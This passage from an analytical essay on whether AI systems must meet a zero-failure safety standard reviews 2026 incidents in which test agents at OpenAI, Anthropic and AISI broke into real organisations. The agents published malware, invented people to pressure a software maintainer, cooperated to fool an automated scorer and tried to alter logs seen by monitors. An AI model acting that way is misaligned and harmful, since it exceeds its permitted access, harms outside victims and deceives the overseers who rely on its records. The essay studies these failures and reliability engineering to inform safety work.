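OpenAI had missed earlier opportunities to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a service crashed, investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They repaired the service, tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an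 earlier response.

After the breach, OpenAI stopped the test, rebuilt the affected systems and ended all training and use of the research model. It cut back network access from its research computers and put separate controls around the sandboxes and the larger clusters that run them. It also expanded a system that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards or the planned changes.

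OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

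In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Another model published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. It also used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. The third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

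The earliest of these breaches happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover any of them until late July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them either. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would have caught the breaches. The timing supports this criticism, since the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement.

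Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests as soon as it found signs of the problem. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company later restarted them with changes to containment and monitoring, along with new rules for outside testers, and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added new checks, including a capture-the-flag exercise deliberately broken so that it has no legitimate solution.

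The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen of these actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

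AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI has since decided to restrict internet access unless testers can justify it, to monitor tests while they run, and to check that exercises can be solved as intended.

### What kept the damage limited

These were all partial failures of some of the most capable AI systems. People cut off the agents' access, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt computers. The data theft was irreversible, but the agents took a limited amount, and the victims could survive the loss.

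OpenAI's loss of control was also partial. It could no longer control which computers its agents could reach or whether they could talk to each other, but it could still end their runs and block access to the model.

The incidents also show how several barriers can fail for the same reason. At Anthropic, the models and the staff both wrongly believed that the models had no internet access. The models therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise, so any reluctance to attack a real target could do little good, and the staff had little reason to look for intrusions on the internet. At OpenAI, isolating the agents from each other and from the internet depended on a single internal service. All three organisations had also switched off filters that normally protect the public, so the incidents are poor evidence about products on sale, though OpenAI's claim that its usual safeguards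 would have flagged the behaviour is again based on its own tests.

Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500. At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. The two rates do not measure the same thing, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and used a difficult exercise, while Anthropic's review covered many kinds of tests. Still, the gap shows that a barrier's failure rate depends on the task, the model and the other barriers in place, so no single figure, like the one in 100 in the calculation, can describe it.

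Luck helped limit the damage. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped at almost the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why. Activity fell sharply afterwards, partly because the agents had found little of use to them, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. AISI says that several of its cases came close to a worse outcome, which human vigilance prevented rather than any technical barrier.

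The agents' aims also mattered, because they were trying to pass a test and had no apparent plan to keep running after it or to prevent anybody from shutting them down. A system with such a plan might have used the same access to copy itself elsewhere or disable the responders' tools. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The incidents show that not every safety failure of a very capable system is total. Failures of stronger systems could still be total, since those systems may be better at hiding their actions and harder to switch off.

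### Whether to treat AI failures as attacks

Yampolskiy's requirement concerns successful attacks, which require an attacker. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that a training process is not an adversary. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that the model's outputs score better, and it uses no information about what the developers fear. A burglar who knows that 99 of a building's 100 windows have alarms will look for the one without, but someone who stumbles against a window will usually hit one with an alarm.

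If Pope is right, a barrier that works 99 times in 100 offers roughly that much protection during training, and several independent barriers multiply the protection. The same barrier may offer very little protection against an attacker. The choice between the two models can therefore change the estimated risk by many orders of magnitude.

The investigation at OpenAI supports part of Pope's objection but complicates the rest. Training can reward a model for finding gaps even when nobody is deliberately looking for them. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. This behaviour, called reward hacking, became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Natural selection similarly produces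 antibiotic-resistant bacteria in hospitals without any intent to defeat the doctors.

This pressure is easier to remove than the motive of a burglar, who would try another house if one were out of reach. No model in OpenAI's tests had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Removing impossible tasks might therefore have prevented much of the trouble, but not all of it. In some of AISI's runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly.

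The usual reply to Pope is that the danger comes from the system that training produces. A misaligned model could study its safeguards and look for ways around them, however it was trained. Early accounts of the July breach suggested that this had not happened. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents did not know they were hacking and were just completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

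More worryingly, Wijk and colleagues later found from the agents' written reasoning that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Their main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others.

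At least a fifth of the agents studied also showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions. The aim was to deceive the scorer, and the investigators saw no case in which an agent reasoned about altering records to deceive people. The two August reports are hard to reconcile on how far the agents got. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their collection, and could not rule out having missed larger ones. If agents can change the records a monitor reads, the monitor may fail for the same reason as the sandbox, and the two should not count as independent barriers.

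The agents were adversaries in the sense that they could study a defence and respond to it. Someone building a sandbox for them should plan as if for a skilled intruder, even if the agents mean no harm. AISI's agents also went beyond technical weaknesses, and the one that invented supporters for its malicious code was targeting a person. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had quoted Schneier's remark that amateurs attack machines while professionals target people.

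The reply to Pope requires a stronger kind of adversary than these agents were, one with a lasting aim that conflicts with its developers' aims and that it pursues from one task to the next. Anthropic reported in July that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Its later assessment, which mentioned severe misalignment, was less reassuring. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test has no reason to continue once it has passed or somebody has corrected the test. A system with a lasting aim would still have a reason to look for another way to achieve it, and the failure rates that developers measured while it was only trying to pass tests would no longer apply.

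## Why a human-level system might need a stricter standard than a human

A human-level AI could do roughly the same intellectual work as a person, so it may seem fair to hold it to the standard that people apply to each other. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker draw a pessimistic conclusion from this comparison in the 2016 paper. They use the name "Safe Human Problem" for the question of how anybody could make sure that a particular person is safe. People have tried to solve it for thousands of years with education, laws, religion, punishment, oaths and love, and have never produced a person who is certain to do no harm. If a human-level AI is at least as hard to make safe, the zero-failure requirement becomes impossible to meet long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

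### Whether AI safety reduces to human safety

The argument has four steps.

1. A general AI and a person are both agents with at least human intelligence, and both can influence their surroundings.
2. The problem of making the AI safe therefore reduces to the problem of making a particular person safe.
3. Nobody can guarantee that a particular person is safe.
4. So nobody can guarantee that a general AI is safe.

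The reduction in step 2 runs in the wrong direction, as does Yampolskiy's later reduction of AI safety to perfect security. Someone who knew how to make any person perfectly safe could do the same for an AI, but developers might still find a method that works only for AI. To reach step 4, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker would have to show that any method for making an AI safe would also make a person safe. The long failure to make people safe would then be evidence that no method can make an AI safe.

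They leave the formal proof for elsewhere and say only that it could use a Turing test restricted to safety. In a Turing test, a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A machine that handled every dangerous situation exactly as a safe person would is presumably safe too. But this again shows only how a safe person would help with AI.

The paper comes closest to the reduction it needs when it compares DNA with source code. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker admit that changing a person's design through DNA is harder in practice than changing an AI's code, but hold that it is "theoretically" just as possible. For an engineer, the practical difference matters more. The comparison is also dated, because a modern AI model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and very little on code that anyone wrote. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in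 2024, Yampolskiy compared developing AI to watering a plant and then testing it to find out what has grown. Still, developers can copy and study those numbers and change any of them, which nobody can do with the connections in a living brain, so a safety method that relied on retraining a model would not work on people.

An AI is also easier to test. An accountant who finds an unlocked safe on her first day will remember it, and may guess that it was a test. A developer can put the same model in front of the same safe ten thousand times, erasing its memory after each trial and changing one detail at a time. Yampolskiy replies that such tests can reveal bad behaviour but never rule it out, because a system may behave well until it has a reason to stop. He points out that people do this too, as when they betray their employers or families. Tests can't provide certainty, but ten thousand trials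 can leave a developer with much less doubt than one job interview leaves an employer, unless the model can tell the trials from real work.

In other respects an AI may be harder to make safe than a person. Wages, prison and family ties influence people because people need money, fear confinement and love their children. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect that even an upload, a hypothetical copy of a human mind running on a computer, would no longer want what people want if it didn't feel hunger or tiredness. Employers also know roughly what a new accountant can do because they have met many people, but a new model may have abilities nobody has thought to test, like the ability of the savants Yampolskiy mentions to multiply 20-digit numbers in their heads.

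So the Safe Human Problem does not establish whether AI safety is easier than human safety or at least as hard. Yampolskiy's more general challenge remains. He notes in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody has published a rigorous argument that the control problem can be solved.

### How societies survive unsafe people

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that the best anyone can hope for is to reduce people's unsafe tendencies to levels that "our society can survive". They mean this as bad news, but societies meet this standard without demanding zero failures. Their paper also suggests how societies do this. It says that people lie and steal, usually "in proportion to how much they can get away with", while truly powerful dictators commit genocide. Most people can't get away with much, because each has little power and the others can respond.

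Organisations use the same principle against insiders who misuse their legitimate access. Separation of duties prevents any one person from controlling every step of a sensitive process. In an accounts department, for example, one clerk approves an invoice, another pays it, and a third person checks the books. A two-person rule requires two people to act together, as when two officers must turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile. Many banks also make traders take two weeks' holiday in a row, so that whoever covers for them has a chance to notice anything odd.

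One unsafe person with ordinary abilities can do enormous harm when these controls are missing and nobody else can step in. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank in Singapore, also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades, which let him hide losses that reached £827 million in 1995 and destroyed the bank. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines then required two people to be in the cockpit at all times.

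The benefit of a second person is easy to calculate. Suppose that each employee has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of being willing to commit a serious betrayal. If a betrayal needs two employees, and their willingness is independent, the chance that both are willing is

(1/10,000)² = 1/100,000,000

This is optimistic, since a dishonest employee can look for an accomplice. But when only one colleague in 10,000 would agree, asking around is very dangerous, because almost everyone will refuse and some will report the request. The two-person rule therefore relies on people being different from one another.

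### How human the motives have to be

Many researchers hope to make AI safe by teaching it human values. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker object that people already have human values and are still not safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about AI but agrees that good values are not enough. In an essay on whether safe AI needs human-like motives, published when he was about to join Anthropic, he points out that on the classic argument for AI risk, even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would take over the world, because it could achieve more of them by being in charge.

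Carlsmith therefore thinks developers should instead aim to build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which is a more modest goal than AI that people could trust to run the future. He is answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their book that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange, inhuman drives. Carlsmith finds this plausible but doesn't think it has to be fatal.

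He compares two uses of a program that recognises cats. The program can have a slightly strange idea of a cat and still sort nearly all photographs correctly. But if it had to produce the most cat-like image possible, it would push that idea to an extreme, and people might not recognise the result as a cat. An AI that tried to make the whole world as good as possible would be like the image-maker, so a small error in its values could ruin everything. An AI that only has to recognise and avoid forbidden actions is more like the sorter, and can tolerate some error.

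People already rely on others whose values differ slightly from their own. Carlsmith imagines Bob and Sally, who both care about honesty but would disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases. If they agree in almost every real situation, a shopkeeper can leave either of them in charge of the till. Similarly, an AI might care about something close to honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still behave honestly wherever it mattered. If tiny differences in values always led to disaster, he adds, people would also have to worry about the differences among themselves.

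This weakens the Safe Human Problem as an argument for zero failures, because it suggests neither a person nor a machine needs a flawless character to be safe. But Carlsmith admits strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in unfamiliar situations. He assumes for much of the argument that the AI is not pretending to be safe, though he remains very worried that it might be. He also thinks AI capable of destroying the world should meet a radically higher standard than a program that labels photographs.

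### A hundred thousand employees and a hundred thousand copies

A company with 100,000 employees, each with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of serious betrayal, should expect about ten cases a year. Suppose it replaces them with 100,000 copies of one AI model. The copies share a flaw that has a one-in-10,000 chance of surfacing in any given year, and when it surfaces, it affects all of them. The average is still ten betrayals a year, but almost every year would have none, and a year in which the flaw surfaced would have 100,000.

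| | Employees who act independently | Copies that share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average betrayals per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with none | 1 in 22,000 | 9,999 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a year with more than 20 | about 1 in 600 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 100,000 betray in one year | 1 in 10^400,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If each betrayal costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year either way. The company can set money aside for ten dishonest employees, but it probably could not survive losing $100 billion at once. That figure assumes that each betrayal costs no more when every copy commits one at once. In a normal year, 99,990 honest employees can catch the dishonest ones, restore the files and serve the customers, but if every copy fails, nobody in the workforce is left to do this.

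The company would also get very little warning of a betrayal by the copies. Its employees commit a few betrayals almost every year, so managers can estimate the risk they pose. The copies would most likely have a perfect record for decades, which would look much better than the employees' record even though the average risk is the same.

A company that wanted to keep the yearly chance of total failure below one in a million would need the shared flaw to be 100 times less likely than a betrayal by any one employee. This is a reason to hold a human-level AI to a stricter standard than a human, even if it is no cleverer or more malicious.

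The example is extreme, because identical copies don't always behave identically when they receive different instructions and work on different files. If the flaw appears only when a copy reads a very unusual document, the copies will fail one at a time, much as employees do. If it appears on a particular date, after a software update, or when a message spreads from one copy to the next, they may all fail together.

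If 99 percent of the risk comes from unusual documents and 1 percent from something that affects every copy, the company should expect 9.9 isolated failures a year and a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing all its copies at once. Each copy's failure rate is still one in 10,000. The danger of a mass failure depends on what causes the misbehaviour, so a developer can learn almost nothing about it by measuring how often a single copy misbehaves. Similarly, measuring how often each safety barrier fails shows almost nothing about the chance that barriers with a shared weakness will fail together.

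Copies have an advantage if they fail one at a time. A developer that catches one copy misbehaving learns about a flaw that all the copies have and can correct it in all of them, whereas a company that catches an employee stealing learns very little about the rest of its staff. Carlsmith similarly writes that if some copies go rogue on especially strange inputs, developers can get the vast majority of the others to help deal with them.

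The attack on Hugging Face weakens this hope, because more than half of OpenAI's agents joined it. The rest did not, so agents built on the same few models can still behave differently. But an employee who suggested breaking into another company would be very unlikely to find most of the staff willing to join.

For the same reason, a two-person rule offers much less protection when it is applied to two copies of one model. If the flaw makes every copy willing to cheat, the chance that two copies are both willing is one in 10,000, the same as for one copy. For two independent employees, it would be one in 100 million. A dishonest copy also doesn't have to risk asking thousands of colleagues, because the first one it asks will agree. Using another developer's model as the checker would help, though perhaps less than it seems to, since developers train their models on similar data with similar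 methods.

### Speed, working hours and access

Even a single agent can need a stricter standard than a person, because it can do more tasks. An agent that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. If it also works ten times as fast, it does 42 times as many tasks. If it were as trustworthy as a person on each task, it would have about a one-in-240 chance of a serious betrayal per year, compared with one in 10,000 for the person. A company with 100,000 such agents should expect about 420 betrayals a year, even if the agents failed independently. To match the ten expected from 100,000 employees, each agent would have to be 42 times as reliable per task as an employee.

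Speed also gives others less time to respond. If an employee needs a month to copy the customer records by hand, a colleague has a month to notice, but an agent may need only a few minutes. In theory, someone could check each of the agent's actions before it takes effect, but people are already falling behind. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week.

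These agents still depend heavily on people, spending about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The waiting gives people chances to catch mistakes, but it is also the obvious thing for a company to cut if it wants more work from its agents. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, quotes a former technology executive who has learned to run no more than two or three agents at a time. She also warns that agents tend to fail silently, whereas ordinary software crashes or shows an error message. One agent in Australia hacked into gyms and removed other people from waiting lists to get its user a place in a Pilates class.

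It is uncertain how much access agents will get. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if an AI system does a job more safely than humans, people will demand that it take over, even in aviation or the power supply. Fridman expected this to take a decade or two because institutions are slow to trust new systems. A careful company could give each agent access only to the files it needs, as it would with a new employee. But agents are most useful when they can move freely between email, accounts and customer records, and a company that gives one agent access to all of these gives up separation of duties.

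### How many agents companies run

Estimates of how many agents companies use differ widely, partly because there is no agreed way to count them. Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice on managing agents, estimates that the average Fortune Global 500 company, among the world's largest by revenue, had fewer than 15 agents in 2025. It forecasts more than 150,000 by 2028, so the example of 100,000 copies in one company may soon be realistic. Only 13 percent of organisations told Gartner they had the right arrangements for governing their agents.

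Some companies already have far more than 15 agents. A Czech supplier of agents says in an iDNES.cz interview, *AI nechodí na oběd a za hodinu pracuje*, that the consultancy McKinsey runs about 25,000 agents alongside 40,000 employees. He adds that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects his company to have 7.5 million agents and 75,000 people within ten years, or a hundred agents per person. Both men sell products that would benefit from such growth.

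Surveys suggest that most companies are at an earlier stage. According to Clark, McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue use agents widely, up from 27 percent a year earlier, as do 22 percent of smaller ones. Inc. Russia describes a Deloitte survey of 501 executives in which only about 15 percent reported using several coordinated agents on a large scale, while 42 percent were still testing a small number.

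Computing power will probably not prevent rapid growth in the number of AI agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models. Running continuously, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye stress that there may not be enough demand for so many agents.

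These figures don't show how many different models the agents run on, which matters more for the risk of a mass failure than the number of agents. If Gartner's forecast is right, the 500 companies will have about 75 million agents in total. If a third of those ran on one model, a flaw in that model would be present in 25 million agents, spread across competing companies that might each believe they had an independent workforce.

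### One system, many systems, or superintelligence

A single human-level system with an ordinary employee's access doesn't need to meet the zero-failure requirement. It may have to be more reliable per task than a person because it does more tasks, but it can't do much damage before somebody stops it. If it controls an aircraft or a missile, it should meet at least the very strict standard set for pilots and launch officers. That standard depends on what the system has access to, not on how general its intelligence is.

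It makes sense to set separate standards for isolated and shared failures in a large population of human-level systems. Companies can tolerate some isolated failures, as they do with employees, but they need a near-zero target for any flaw that could affect most of the population at once. If millions of agents failed together and cooperated, they would be more like a hostile country whose citizens already worked in everyone else's companies than like a dishonest workforce. Separation of duties, a common control against dishonest employees, is not designed for that kind of threat. The comparison does not show that the loss would be total, since countries have fought terrible wars without killing everybody. The danger would be greater if the agents could use their combined labour to build something more capable than themselves.

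Much of what keeps employees honest might not work on a superintelligence. Carlsmith says four aspects of an AI's motives affect whether it will try to seize power: how content it is with what it can get by behaving well, how strongly it objects to the means of seizing power, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power. A cashier may leave the till alone because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, is afraid of prison, and doesn't need the money very badly. A human-level AI that people watch closely also has reason to fear failure, but that fear would not restrain a system that could take over easily.

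Its objections to particular methods might not help much either, because a system that refused to lie might find one of many ways to take over without lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and Carlsmith thinks it is most serious when a system has very many routes to power. Whether superior intelligence would provide that many routes is disputed. If it wouldn't, the case for treating superintelligence differently is much weaker.

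The need for a stricter standard therefore depends on a system's capability rather than on whether it is a person or a machine. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker accept this when they write that people with artificially enhanced intelligence and an IQ above 250 would be as dangerous to everyone else as any artificial superintelligence. One failure by a being of either kind might leave nobody able to respond, so these beings are the strongest candidates for the zero-failure requirement. Even then, the argument supports zero failures rather than a very small number only if no chance of losing everything is acceptable. Carlsmith does not demand zero, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down power. He wants people to use less capable AI to find an alternative before they have to rely on such systems.

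## Whether zero or near-zero failure can be achieved and shown

Yampolskiy's fifth premise is that every security system eventually fails, and he concludes from it that nobody can meet the zero-failure requirement. But "zero failures" can mean either that no failure ever happens or that no failure is possible. An airline that closes after thirty years without a crash had zero crashes, although one of its planes could have crashed on any day. An AI developer could likewise have zero catastrophes without having made them impossible. If a system has a 99 percent chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe, the most likely number of catastrophes in that century is zero, though the developer can't promise it.

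Building a system that rarely fails is also different from showing that it rarely fails. A system might meet a target of one failure in a billion hours without anyone being able to show that it does.

### Strict targets outside AI

Aviation regulators set lower permitted probabilities for more severe failures. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that causes passengers physical distress may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. One that kills or seriously injures a few people may happen once in 10 million hours. A catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the plane, may happen once in a billion hours.

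The last figure comes from British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that those systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways and divided the risk equally among them, which allowed each one catastrophe per billion hours. If all hundred were at the limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would have one catastrophe a year on average. The FAA denies that these numbers are goals for the accident rate, and has kept them because aircraft in service have been acceptably safe.

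The same guidance also defines the standard in words. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen during the operational life of all planes of that type. Engineers therefore aim for no catastrophes in practice but accept that the probability is above zero.

American nuclear weapons have similar targets. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance that a weapon detonates before receiving its arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any one accident, such as a plane crash or a fire. For an arsenal of 4,000 weapons, the lifetime target implies at most a one in 250,000 chance that any of them explodes by mistake in normal conditions.

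These limits date from 1968. Before then, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, it was unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or to a lifetime. The difference is large, since a risk of one in a million per weapon per year would give 4,000 weapons an 11 percent chance of at least one accidental explosion in thirty years. One early study for the military assumed that Americans would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended a limit of one accidental explosion in 125 years for atomic bombs.

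Cryptographers set the odds of an attacker guessing a key by choosing its length. The shortest key in AES, the US government's standard cipher, has 128 bits, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second for a century would have about a one-in-100-billion chance of finding the right one. Each extra bit halves that chance with almost no extra computation for the user, much as each extra $100,000 of security spending halves the chance of a breach in the more optimistic of Gordon and Loeb's two formulas. But a longer key doesn't prevent a thief from stealing it or exploiting a mistake in the program that uses it.

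### From a century to a single decision

Suppose people want a 99 percent chance of getting through the next century without an AI catastrophe. If the risk *p* is the same every year, then

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.99, and so *p* ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000 a year. This is a lenient target if the catastrophe is extinction, because a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives a year.

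Even so, the target looks extremely strict when it is spread over individual decisions. A million AI systems that each make 1,000 decisions a day make 365 billion decisions a year. If every decision could be fatal and all were equally risky, the highest tolerable risk per decision would be

0.0001 / 365,000,000,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^−16

or about 3 in 10 quadrillion.

Part of the reason is that a decision is a very small unit. In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, did the same calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, a program that handles ten inputs a second may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a quadrillion. The figure for AI is only ten times stricter.

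Most decisions also could not be fatal. Picking the wrong font or paying an invoice twice could not end civilisation, because the agent lacks the necessary access, somebody would notice, or another barrier would stop the damage. If only one decision in a billion could be fatal, the million systems would make 365 such decisions a year, and each could carry a risk of about 3 in 10 million.

It may be hard to tell which decisions those are. An agent could rent a computer, order a chemical and hire a courier, and each step would look harmless alone. The division also assumes the risks are independent. Suppose a flaw in a shared model made all million systems fail on the same day. The number of decisions would then hardly matter, and the developer would have to keep the yearly chance of that event below one in 10,000.

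### What testing can show

A tester who runs a system *n* times without a failure has learned that its failure rate is probably low, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would make the result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

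To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion by calculating the expected wait for a single failure. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, the expected wait is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They note that the systems are so expensive that nobody is likely to test more than ten.

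Copies of an AI model are much cheaper, and a million of them could run for 3 billion hours in about four months. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to the target of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, with a million systems in use.

| Share of decisions that could be fatal | Such decisions per year | Highest tolerable risk per decision | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 365 billion | 3 in 10 quadrillion | 11 quadrillion |
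| 1 in 1,000 | 365 million | 3 in 10 trillion | 11 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 365,000 | 3 in 10 billion | 11 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 365 | 3 in 10 million | 11 million |

The testing in the top row would take the whole population of systems 30,000 years of ordinary use. The 11 million trials in the bottom row are feasible, since a thousand copies could finish them in about 30 hours if each trial takes ten seconds. Butler and Finelli likewise exempt systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly, but they add that few real-time systems are like this.

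Testers can therefore sometimes run enough trials, but the trials also have to resemble the real decisions, and somebody has to judge every result correctly. A test of whether an AI would help to design a plague is useless if the AI can detect that the laboratory is imaginary. Running 11 million variations on the situations that the testers thought of provides no evidence about the ones they missed. The rule assumes that tests are a random sample of real use, but an attacker looks for inputs that are rare in normal use.

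Fixing bugs during testing doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which programmers tested a program, removed the bug that made it fail, and tested it again. After the first six bugs were removed, its failure probability had fallen from 98 percent per input to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because it would almost never cause a failure. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. AI developers face a further difficulty because they often replace their models, and a record of safe operation applies only to the old model.

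Specialists in software reliability mostly agree about these limits. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, writes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing but includes a warning that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

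Language models do allow one shortcut that aircraft software does not. A model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, so a tester can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to give it. If the answer has ten words and the model would choose each with a probability of one in ten, the chance of the whole answer is one in 10 billion, which the tester can calculate from a single prompt. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used such probabilities to forecast rare behaviour. They measured how the highest risk found for any prompt in a sample rises as the sample grows, then extrapolated to the much larger number of prompts that a model receives in use.

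This method can estimate failure rates too low to appear in an ordinary test, but it still relies on extrapolation. The forecast holds if later prompts come from the same population as the sample. It may fail if an attacker searches for the worst prompt, or if the model contains a flaw that no prompt in the sample came close to triggering. A harmful answer can also take billions of different forms, and calculating the probability of one form does not give the probability of the others.

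At present, developers rarely need such refined methods to find failures, because ordinary testing is quite good at showing that a system misses a strict target. In Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests, for example, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems in about one run in 23,500.

### Adding up several imperfect systems

Nobody can test one system enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion, so engineers may try to combine several that they can test. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails on one input in a million, and the computer uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input a second, the system then has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour.

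The result holds only if the teams' mistakes are independent. If the teams tend to make the same mistakes, the chance could be as high as about one in 100. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and several versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing cannot show that two versions of a program fail independently when the required failure rate is very low. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably still reveal no joint failure. An engineer would then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's safety by a factor of 1,000. A developer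 who uses one AI model to check another has the same problem, as does anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several safety barriers.

### How engineers justify targets they cannot test

The FAA relies on design requirements as well as probability estimates. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer says it is, unless the physics or the required conditions make that failure implausible. Engineers must also look for causes that could disable several systems at once, such as a fire or a maintenance error. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and asks manufacturers to control errors through how they write, check and document a design. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

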